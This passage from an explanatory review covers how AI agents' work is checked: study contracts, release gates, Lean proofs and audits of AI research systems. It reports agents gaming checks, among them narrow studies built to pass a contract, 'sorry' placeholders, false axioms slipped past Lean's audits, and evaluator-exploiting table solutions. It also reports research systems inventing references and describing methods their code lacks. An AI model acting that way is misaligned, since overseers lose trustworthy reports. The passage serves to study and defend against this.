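A fixed plan can hinder research, since a good researcher changes the plan when the first results are surprising. Waks and Glocker therefore fix the adaptation policy *Π* instead of the exact path. The policy lists which decisions may depend on the results, which settings the agent may search, and when it may stop. To go beyond the policy, the agent can request an amendment or start an exploratory branch, whose findings have a lower status.

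In the X-ray study, the agent might notice that the new program does badly on images from one old scanner. It could investigate right away, but it would have to report the finding as exploratory until a new approved study confirmed it. The extra study takes time, but this rule leaves the agent free to follow up on surprises. It is unclear whether the rule works in practice, because only the part of the policy that governs attempts and retries is running. A study with no clear question yet probably shouldn't have a contract at all.

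### Identical files, different requirements

Waks and Glocker also argue that even the most capable reviewer cannot detect some faults from the output alone. Suppose an agent delivers a folder without a file that breaks down accuracy by age group. The right verdict is to reject the folder if the hospital's contract requires this file, but to accept the same folder if the contract makes the file optional and the agent has met every other condition.

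A reviewer who sees only the folder cannot tell which case applies. A fixed rule gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If the reviewer instead accepts the folder with probability *a* and otherwise rejects it, the probability of a false acceptance in the first case is *a*, and the probability of a false rejection in the second is 1 − *a*. These always add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The reviewer can avoid both errors only by declining to answer.

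The argument is sound, but it applies only when the folder contains no trace of the requirement. If the agent claims that the program works at every hospital but includes data from only one, a careful reader can see the mismatch without the contract. Even when there is no trace, the reviewer needs the requirements but doesn't have to be a program. A person or an AI model with a copy of the contract could also notice the missing file.

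### Eight planted faults

To see which faults reviewers miss in practice, Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages. The packages in each pair were identical except for a fault planted in one. A checking program, given both the approved study and the resulting package, blocked all eight faulty packages and none of the eight sound ones.

Eighteen AI judges, all models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then examined the 16 packages one at a time without the approved study. They never called a faulty package sound: in 144 cases, they flagged a defect in 104, declined to decide in 32, and gave no usable answer in 8. On the sound packages, they gave the right answer in 74 of 144 cases and declined to decide in 63.

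| Planted fault | Judges who flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| The software or settings differ from the approved ones | 18 |
| The compared methods had unequal seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| The claim goes beyond the data | 17 |
| Files needed to repeat the study are missing from its list | 17 |
| The agent ran a different workload | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
| The division of the data into training and test sets is missing | 2 |
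| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The judges caught 94% of the first six faults, which leave a visible contradiction in the package, and 8% of the two omissions. This fits the argument about identical files, but the experiment can't confirm it because the checking program had the approved study and a rule written for the fault in each pair. The judges had neither and had to look for any defect. A fair comparison would give both the same information and task. Waks and Glocker propose such a test but haven't run it, and they don't claim that the program is a better reviewer.

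The judges' instructions may also have lowered their scores on the omissions. The instructions listed a missing results file and an undeclared data split as defects, but judges were also warned that "Absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and told to decline if they lacked information. A cautious judge could reasonably decline in both cases. The percentages probably don't carry over to real studies, because the researchers wrote all the packages, faults and rules themselves, and 18 verdicts on one package are not 18 independent tests.

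### Work that is easier to review

A contract can also help the person or model that reads the result. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared giving coding agents an explicit contract with giving them an ordinary request, which described the same task the way a colleague would. The contract stated the goal, the files and commands the agent could use, the expected tests, the acceptance criteria, and the evidence the agent had to return, including known limitations.

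Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on ten small tasks, such as repairing a login check or updating documentation, in a program of about 600 lines. In all 64 runs, the work passed hidden checks and no agent changed a file it wasn't supposed to touch, so the contract could not have improved correctness.

The contract did change the reports. Schmalbach paired 30 runs that used a contract with 30 that used an ordinary request. Three AI reviewers, who weren't told which kind of request the agent had received, rated whether each report contained enough evidence. Of the 90 paired scores, 62 favored the contract, none favored the ordinary request, and 28 were ties. The average rating was 4.73 out of 5 with a contract and 3.90 without one.

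| Included in the report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with a report template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only the template required the last two items, and no agent included them unprompted, so anyone who wants an agent to list the remaining risks should ask for them. The template figures come from only four runs.

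The gain is partly a result of the study's design, since the contract asked for evidence and the reviewers then rated that evidence. Their decisions to accept or reject the work barely changed. The reviewers were also copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that did the work, and may have liked reports in their own style. People might find a report twice as long harder to use. The contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%, which is reasonable if someone else has to approve the work but wasteful if nobody reads the report.

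### Gates that hold back doubtful results

A contract can also control which results an automated workflow releases. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) built a release gate of this kind for scientific calculations. Each of their two workflows starts with a shared step, then splits into two branches that produce one result each. A fault in the shared step can spoil both results, while a fault in one branch leaves the other branch's result sound.

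Before a run, the contract fixes the accuracy each result needs, the required and optional checks, the permitted repairs, and a budget. During the run, the gate works as follows:

1. If a required check fails or is missing, the gate blocks that result and everything that depends on it. The other branch continues.
2. The gate may retry the step, repair it from approved inputs, or run optional checks.
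3. Before release, it goes back through everything the result depends on, and looks for changed files, outdated versions and unresolved problems.
4. In some versions, it also estimates the probability *p* that the result is invalid, and releases the result only if *p* is below 1/6.

The threshold follows from the penalties the researchers chose. Failing to deliver a valid result carries a penalty of 30 units, and releasing an invalid one adds another 150. If *p* is the probability that a result is invalid, releasing it has an expected penalty of 180*p*, while withholding it has a penalty of 30. Releasing therefore has the lower expected penalty when *p* < 30/180 = 1/6. A team that set a larger penalty for releasing invalid results would have a lower threshold.

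The researchers tested the gate on 60 cases containing a total of 120 results. They planted faults in many of the cases, such as outdated inputs and silent numerical errors, and a separate program determined which released results were valid.

| Rule for releasing results | Valid results released | Invalid results released | Optional checks added | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | 0 | 13.00 |
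| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with repairs | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk estimate from the result alone | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
| Risk estimate from the result and its inputs | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Fixed rules, with every result checked | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Fixed rules, with random results checked | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

(The first two rules run every check as standard, so they add none.)

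The fixed rules released 37 invalid results because the condition for adding optional checks was never met. Checking every result eliminated these errors. Using the better risk estimate also eliminated them, with 31% fewer checks, but it released fewer valid results. It isn't clear that the estimate was good at selecting which results to check, because random checks did almost as well, and 60 cases are too few to distinguish 0 invalid releases from 3.

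The risk estimate based on the result alone released nothing invalid, but it also rejected valid results. In one workflow, it withheld all 20 results that came from cases without any fault, and it released almost nothing.

Language models did not measurably improve results when they chose repairs and reviewed releases inside the gate. Two of the three models in the main test matched the gate's decisions exactly, and the third reduced the number of valid results. As reviewers, the models approved all 846 results they saw, many of them invalid. But they had instructions to approve any result without an open problem, so the test doesn't measure how well a model would review if free to object.

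Acharya and colleagues designed both the faults and the checks, so the checks were likely to catch those faults. None of the 106 releases under the better risk estimate were invalid, but even if the releases had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true invalid rate of almost 3%. They weren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

### Checking the inputs but not the reasoning

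Some requirements are too vague for a program to check. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominent", but an agent can usually tell a large red banner from a footnote.

Matsakis lets the agent decide whether the warning is prominent, but requires it to write an *evidence file*. The file contains the agent's reasoning and a list of the inputs it used, such as the code that displays the warning and the tests for it. Every time someone changes the project, a program checks that each requirement has an evidence file and that the listed inputs are accurate. If someone redesigns a form, the check fails, and the agent has to reconsider whether the warning is prominent.

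The program doesn't check the reasoning. An agent could list the right code, write "the warning is clearly visible", and pass even if the text is gray on a gray background. The file does give later reviewers a fixed record to check. Another agent, perhaps a better one, can reread the reasoning months later and find what the first one overlooked. Matsakis calls this a "correctness ratchet" because the project should improve with each review. Matsakis bases this hope on experience with a few projects, including one at Amazon, and gives no error rates. A later agent could also replace good reasoning with bad.

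Evidence files suit projects whose requirements are still changing. Matsakis warns that too much rigor too early can be a problem, and that people won't pay for a formal proof if it costs more than the mistake it would prevent. A rough requirement is still useful because seeing where it fails helps people write a better one.

### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a formal proof before an AI agent can take any action. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A fee of 300 euros is held back until the trip is ready.

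The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the fee. The agent must submit each action with a proof that it respects all three limits, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. If the agent tries to book a partner hotel with a rating of 5, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock doesn't make the booking. If a fake email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks that too, without having to identify the email as fake. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted, the agency gets its fee, and the family can't refuse to pay.

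Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. This prevents harm that a check at the end would catch too late. For example, a passport can't be taken back once it has been sent. The agent can still change its plans, since any action with a valid proof is allowed. The guarantee depends on the Airlock working correctly and on accurate descriptions of what the booking and payment tools do. If a hotel can charge more than the description allows, the family can go over budget despite a valid proof.

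Part of the contract also depends on an AI model, which the two sides choose in advance to rate the hotels from photos and reviews. The contract treats its rating as true, so if the model gives a dirty hotel an 8, the booking still meets the contract.

The contract may also leave something out. Nothing in it stops the agent from booking a highly rated hotel two hours from the city. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms, and suggest using templates that others have already reviewed. Templates help with common omissions, such as a missing spending limit, but they help less with a requirement specific to this family that they forgot to mention. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* makes the same point about laboratories, where reliable code can carry out a request exactly as approved even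 though the agent chose the wrong operation.

### When the contract becomes the target

An agent can exploit a contract, as it can any other measure of success. Waks and Glocker note that an agent rewarded for the number of claims that pass could propose narrow studies that are certain to succeed but worthless as research. To prevent this, they suggest fixing a difficult question and the claim it must support, recording every study that the agent narrows or abandons, and measuring scientific value separately from the contract. They haven't tested whether contracts remain useful when agents are rewarded this way.

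Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can be perfect in general. Suppose a gate has to accept or reject every possible program, and must always reach a decision. A program counts as good if it eventually outputs 1. Now take a program that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts it, the program outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a bad program.
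- If the gate rejects it, the program outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a good one.

A classical theorem in logic guarantees that there are self-referring programs for which the gate is wrong whatever it decides. Randomizing the gate doesn't solve this, because no randomized gate can keep its error rate at or below one third for every program.

As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the proof is close to a well-known result in computer science. It shows that for any given gate, some program defeats it, but not that ordinary agents will write such a program. The problem is also easier in practice, because a real gate can set a time limit and consider a finite number of candidates. It can then run every candidate and always be right about what happens within the limit.

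The gate in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* has only 72 possible inputs, so the researchers checked its five rules on all of them. With the gate in place, a small model improved from 20% to 70% on tasks it hadn't practiced on. The exhaustive check covers the gate's logic, but the gate still depends on the quality of the tests that supply its inputs.

Even a gate that is always right within its limit can approve updates that make the result worse over many rounds. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score measured within the limit rises every time while the true score falls. For example, each new version of a server might handle more requests in a ten-minute test but also leak more memory, so that it crashes after five days, then three, then one. The gate would approve each version based on a correct ten-minute result. Running each version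 for a week would reveal the problem, but then the agent could try only one version a week.

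## What does a formal proof settle, and what does it leave to judgment?

No gate can correctly judge every program unaided, but it can require each program's author to supply a proof that the program meets its specification. Checking the proof is far easier than judging the program, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The gate will reject good programs that come without a proof, but it should never accept a program that breaks its specification.

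### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean is the one behind most of the results below. Suppose an agent has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Someone defines "even": a whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
2. Someone states the theorem: if *a* and *b* are even, then so is *a* + *b*.
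3. The agent looks for a proof, and finds that if *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*).
4. Lean expands this into elementary steps, such as substituting 2*k* for *a*.
5. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, compares every step with the rules of its logic, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

If the agent had written 2*km* instead of 2(*k* + *m*), the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent is careful, careless or dishonest.

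Checking the statement of a theorem matters most when its proof is too long to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 came as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. Nobody will read all of that, but Mathlib, Lean's main library, states the hypothesis itself in a few lines that a specialist can check.

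### Gaps, axioms and bugs in the kernel

A proof described as "checked in Lean" can still be unfinished. An agent can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the step with only a warning. An agent can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom may be the theorem itself. A third shortcut, native_decide, settles a calculation by running compiled code, so readers have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. *h1* (2026), which describes an automated prover, includes instructions under which all three count as cheating if the prover presents them as a finished proof.

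Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and these shortcuts normally appear on the list. But code written by an agent may interfere with the listing. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes attacks that got false axioms past Lean's auditing commands. It is safer to export the finished proof and replay it in a fresh copy of the kernel.

The kernel can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent *soundness bug*, a fault that can let a false statement through, and acknowledges that there could be more. One false statement can be used to prove anything. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 7 gives 0 = 7. DeMillo and Lipton worry that an undetected fault in a shared library could spread to everything built on it. Independent checkers reduce the risk, although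 they can miss the same faults as the original.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. An agent that searches for anything the kernel will accept is more likely to find one, just as the searches described earlier found programs that a learned verifier scored too highly.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

The other weak point is the specification. Suppose a company asks an agent for a sorting program with a proof, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof of this.

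The table shows how the company could close the hole, with 2, 1, 1 as the input.

| The specification requires | A bad output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Output in order | An empty list |
| Output in order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, and exactly the values found in the input | 1, 2, 2 |
| Output in order, each value as often as in the input | None |

The last specification allows only one output for any given list of numbers. The smallest number must come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

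The specification still leaves things out. If the program sorts customer records by age, customers of the same age can come out in any order, which is a nuisance if the list was alphabetical before. The specification also sets no time limit. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one would satisfy it, but 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and at a billion orders per second the program could run for 77 years.

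The company can test a specification the way Chen tested oracles, by submitting programs that ought to fail. The program that returns nothing is a good one to start with. This method finds only the holes that somebody thinks to look for.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Mathematicians have the same problem with definitions. DeMillo and Lipton use the example of Euler's formula. For a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is supposed to be 2. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, but had no way of saying so in 1750. A picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another century of counterexamples to settle which solids the formula covered.

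Formal definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. These conventions are convenient and consistent, but an author who forgets them may prove something other than the intended theorem.

The order of a few words can matter just as much. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials in *n* bits whose values stay between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture says that if the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many bits there are.

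Suppose an agent formalized this carelessly and let the bound depend on *n*. The influences of all the bits always add up to at least 4*v*, so at least one bit has an influence of 4*v*/*n* or more. That is a standard inequality with a short proof. Lean would accept it as a proof of this version of the conjecture, but nobody would learn anything about quantum computers from it.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model, according to its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Lean accepted that proof, as well as the final version after the system had improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it because Lean certified it and because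 experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts have already written an exposition. The two reasons cover different mistakes, since Lean would catch a wrong step deep in the argument and the experts would notice if the argument were about the wrong polynomials.

The theorem means a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. One computer scientist nevertheless told 137,000 followers that it ended the dream of quantum supremacy. As Aaronson points out, the theorem has no effect on Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern in its input. Even when a theorem is correctly stated and its proof is certified, people can still misdescribe it.

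Experts can also disagree about whether a formal statement is the right one. Liu notes such a dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which has a certificate of about 230,000 lines.

### Errors that human readers missed

DeMillo and Lipton doubt that formal proofs are worth much, even when they check completely. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which others read, criticize, simplify and use the proof. In their view, a certificate carries only one bit of information, verified or not verified.

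Formal verification can be valuable. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under the company's direction wrote a complete version in 24 days. It has 43.1 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, or nearly 2,900 for each original page.

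Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A more serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to use a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) says that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong.

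This gives both sides some support. A faulty argument got through the social process and into the most famous collective proof in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this process is better at catching errors. But the mathematicians were right about the theorem, perhaps because they understood the subject.

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 is less conclusive. DeMillo and Lipton cite the withdrawals that followed as evidence of a fragile process. Xena, however, notes that the three retracted papers had a sign error and came without Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts included Lean code. Even if retractions had nothing to do with Lean, there would be about a one in six chance that all three retracted papers lacked it, so this isn't strong evidence for Lean either.

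DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at 162, or 22% of the total, so when a paper has "some Lean code", that code may often cover only part of the paper. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and as of November nobody had done this systematically for the OpenAI collection.

### The technical debt of correct proofs

In software, *technical debt* is the extra work that a quick solution leaves for the people who maintain it. Henry Cohn applies the idea to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a September 15 guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. His complaint is about how AI proofs are written, not whether they are correct. Current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and they often produce what he calls "math slop", which may be correct and even contain new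 ideas but is miserable to read. Human work often goes through such a stage too, but its authors try to clean it up.

Cohn thinks understanding matters even to people who only want answers. Someone who lacks it usually can't tell which question would help them most, so an answer on its own is often an answer to the wrong question. A discovery also has little effect until others have absorbed it. That takes a lot of work, and mathematicians get less credit for it than for the discovery, though Cohn expects the way credit is given to change.

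A proof can be formally checked before people understand it. OpenAI's October collection included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, expects OpenAI's results to be true but leaves open whether the manuscripts contain proofs that people can learn from.

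Tao shares much of this concern. Four days before Cohn's essay, he published a declaration in which 25 Fields medalists, including him, objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). In an October talk, he explained that solving problems was a good proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics while proofs were rare (Tao 2026, *Math 2.0*). Now that proofs are abundant, he argues, maximizing the number of solved problems no longer serves those goals and is harmful.

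Others disagree, though not in direct reply to Cohn. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. No individual could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and interpreting an AI proof may likewise take many people. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, considers the appeal to understanding a fairy tale, because mathematicians have always rewarded whoever proved a theorem first over whoever explained it best.

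An unreadable proof is hard to use even if Zibrowius is right about the rewards, but how much that matters depends on what someone wants from the result. A computer scientist can rely on the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem without knowing why it is true. Someone who wants to adapt its method to another problem needs an exposition, which experts produced within weeks for this theorem.

### How far proofs reach into software

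*seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the core of an operating system, 8,700 lines of C code, is correct. The proof took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. It assumes that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware work correctly.

Few companies could afford that. Agents may make it affordable, since they wrote 43.1 million lines for Axiom in less than a month, although their best-known proofs are still of theorems, not programs that people use. Matsakis expects to make much more use of Lean and similar tools for the programming language Rust, such as Verus and Creusot. But an agent still needs time to produce a proof, and a developer may have to wait for it after every change.

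Writing the specification remains a problem too. Matsakis gives an example from an Amazon project that adds up how much memory depends on each software library. If library A gives way to B and C, and both give way to D, then the memory of a group of servers that uses A must count toward D, but only once. A careless program would follow both routes and count 10 terabytes as 20. The precise version is

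*M*(D) = sum of *m*(*f*) over all server groups *f* that use D or any library that leads to D,

where *m*(*f*) is the memory of group *f*. Each group appears once in the sum, however many routes lead to D. The idea is simple, but Matsakis doubts that programmers will write such formulas by hand, and expects them to describe the goal to an agent and let it fill in the details. The agent then writes both the program and the definition of success, so a person still has to check that the formula says what the team meant.

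### Claims about the world

Tao also explains in his talk that mathematics suits this method well because a proof can be confirmed without real-world data or experiments. Most of what agents report does need such evidence. For example, no proof can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure, or that a new server will be faster on next month's traffic.

A proof can establish what follows *if* certain conditions hold. Take the email program from earlier, which sorted 87% of its test emails correctly on the rerun, and suppose there were 400 of them. If they are independent random draws from the emails the program will face, and nobody used them to choose the program, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of the test score being off by *ε* or more is at most

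2*e*^(−2*nε*²),

where *n* is the number of emails. With *n* = 400 and *ε* = 0.068, this comes to about 5%, so the company could be 95% confident that the true accuracy is between about 80% and 94%. Lean can check every step of that theorem. It can't check whether the emails were a random sample, and in the example they weren't, because live emails included languages that the test set lacked.

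## How can a claim be traced to its evidence?

An agent's report may contain hundreds of claims that need evidence, which makes it hard to judge as a whole. It is more practical to split the report into separate claims, find the evidence each one is based on, and check whether it supports the claim.

### One sentence, four claims

Suppose the agent that built the email program writes this (invented) sentence: "Our neural network with three layers sorts 87% of emails correctly, which beats the 82% that Novak (2019) reported for keyword rules." The sentence contains four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

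| Claim | Evidence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Number: the program sorts 87% correctly | A line in the test log | Supported: 348 of 400 emails were correct |
| Citation: Novak reported 82% for keyword rules | Novak's paper | Supported: the paper exists and gives this figure |
| Method: the program is a neural network with three layers | The code | Not supported: the code builds two layers |
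| Conclusion: the program beats keyword rules | The number and the citation | Not supported: Novak tested different emails |

The conclusion fails even though the two claims behind it are true.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose two measures in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source. *Provenance soundness* is the share of links between claims and cited sources where the source supports the claim. They define soundness for citations, but the same calculation works for logs and code. In the example, every claim has a link, so coverage is 100%. Soundness is 50%, counting one link per claim.

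A program can measure coverage by counting, but measuring soundness requires a judgment about meaning. For soundness, Rasheed and colleagues propose having a model rate each link from 0 to 1 and counting the links above a threshold, so the result depends on the model and the threshold. They also want to measure how many conflicts between sources a report discloses and how many minutes an expert needs to check a claim. If checking takes about as long as redoing the research, they don't consider the report auditable.

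Agents often cite real papers that don't support the claim, partly because many search tools rank papers by how similar their content is to the query. If one study finds that a drug relieves a symptom and another finds that it doesn't, both rank highly because they cover the same drug and symptom. An agent can tell the two studies apart by reading them, but it may not if it cites straight from the search results.

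### How ScientistOne keeps its links

ScientistOne, the Google system whose audit found the score errors described earlier, follows a standard called Chain-of-Evidence. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the standard's two requirements: every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim. These requirements are close to coverage and soundness. The standard covers the four kinds of claim in the table above and applies equally to papers written by people.

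The system builds the links while it works:

1. **Reading.** Starting from two to four papers, it follows references and citations in a scholarly database, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Its references come from the database, not from the model's memory.
2. **Experiments.** A separate evaluator scores each solution, and the system keeps the scores and logs as a read-only record.
3. **Outline.** The system drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to a log line, a score, a reference or an experiment.
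4. **First check.** Ordinary code confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score is right. An AI model then looks for exaggeration, contradictions and missing comparisons, and the system revises the outline.
5. **Writing and second check.** The system turns the outline into a paper and compares every claim with its source again, because rewording can change what a claim says. It corrects or removes claims that fail.

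At the end it strips out the tags, so someone who has only the finished paper can't follow the links.

Of 639 numerical claims that Meng and colleagues counted across 15 papers, 627 (98.1%) matched the log line each one cited. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in a description of a graphics processor. But the check allows a difference of 5%, so a claim of 91% would match a log entry of 87%. A claim can also match a log line that records a different quantity from the one the sentence describes.

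### What the audit found in 75 papers

Besides rerunning the scores, the audit made three checks on the 15 papers from each system:

- **References.** A program looks up each reference in several scholarly databases, and an AI model examines near matches.
- **Specification violations.** Five AI judges read the code, the task and the evaluator, and a majority decides whether the solution breaks the rules of the task.
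- **Method and code.** AI judges compare the paper's description of its method with the submitted code. They flag a paper only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

People confirmed every reference and violation that the audit flagged, and a sample of the judgments about methods.

| System | References that don't exist | Papers with a specification violation | Papers whose method matches the code |
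|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, which explains most of the invented references. AutoResearchClaw's three faulty references were all the same entry, a real paper listed under the wrong title in a file that comes with the system. The check only tests whether a cited paper exists, so a real paper that contradicts the claim would pass.

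Comparing a paper's stated method with its code catches errors that a rerun misses. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, within about 3% of the rerun average of 3,214. The paper described a fast approximation that avoided running the full simulator, but the code ran it every time. In AutoResearchClaw, the stage that writes the paper has no access to how the solution works, so it makes up a method to fit the experiment's description.

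ScientistOne's only mismatch was similar. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. In their summary for Google's research blog, Meng and Pfister give "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the *other* systems claimed. Checking that the cited paper exists would not have caught this.

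ScientistOne's perfect score on specification violations is also doubtful. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse its work on rows that begin with the same text. Some solutions ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then put the original column names back, so a city could end up under "customer name". The evaluator counted rows and characters but didn't check that values stayed in the right columns. Three systems' solutions did this. A majority of judges flagged it for AI-Researcher, but only two of five did for DeepScientist and one of five for ScientistOne, so the reported violations include only AI-Researcher's. Most of AI Scientist-v2's ten violations arose because the system was a poor fit for these tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on violations or methods.

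ScientistOne's internal checks resemble the audit's, and the same team designed both. Its high scores therefore mainly show that it works as its designers intended on optimization problems with a fixed evaluator. It leads AI-Researcher by only two papers on whether the described method matches the code.

### Reading the code and running it

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker called ReAgent and tests it on reports by AutoSOTA, another team's research system. ReAgent extracts each claim from a report, along with the data, settings and result the claim mentions, and finds the code that should support it. It reads the code to see whether it matches the claim, then runs the experiments and compares the results with those reported. ReAgent may correct a file path or install missing software, but it must not change the method.

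Nearly half of the 188 repositories that AutoSOTA's makers released couldn't be audited, because 79 lacked data or a trained model, 10 lacked code, and 3 lacked a report. AI models helped the researchers look for problems in the other 96, and the researchers confirmed each problem themselves. They found at least one mismatch between claims and code in 28 of these repositories. The most common mismatches were code that did something substantially different from the description (10 cases) and test data that leaked into training or tuning (7).

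| Correct verdicts on 96 repositories | ReAgent | Codex, a general coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the claims? | 78.1% | 41.7% |
| Does running the code support the results? | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Both verdicts correct | 70.8% | 35.4% |

ReAgent's 78.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a checker that approved the code in every repository would be right about 68 of the 96, or 70.8%. ReAgent was more useful than that because it caught 23 of the 28 repositories with mismatches, but it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones, according to counts worked out from the published percentages. About four in ten of its alarms were therefore false, and a person would have to check every alarm. The 90.6% is also generous, because an experiment that won't run counts as failing to support the results. ReAgent therefore gets credit for failing on a repository that the researchers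 couldn't reproduce either, whatever the reason it failed.

The test shows why a checker should both read the code and run it. Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers, 8 had code that didn't match the claims. ReAgent caught 7 of them by reading the code. In one report, the agent said it had improved estimates of a treatment's effect by adding each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment, but the code used a different technique. Rerunning the code can't reveal that kind of error, which would mislead anyone who tried to use the method elsewhere.

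### Can agents reproduce published results?

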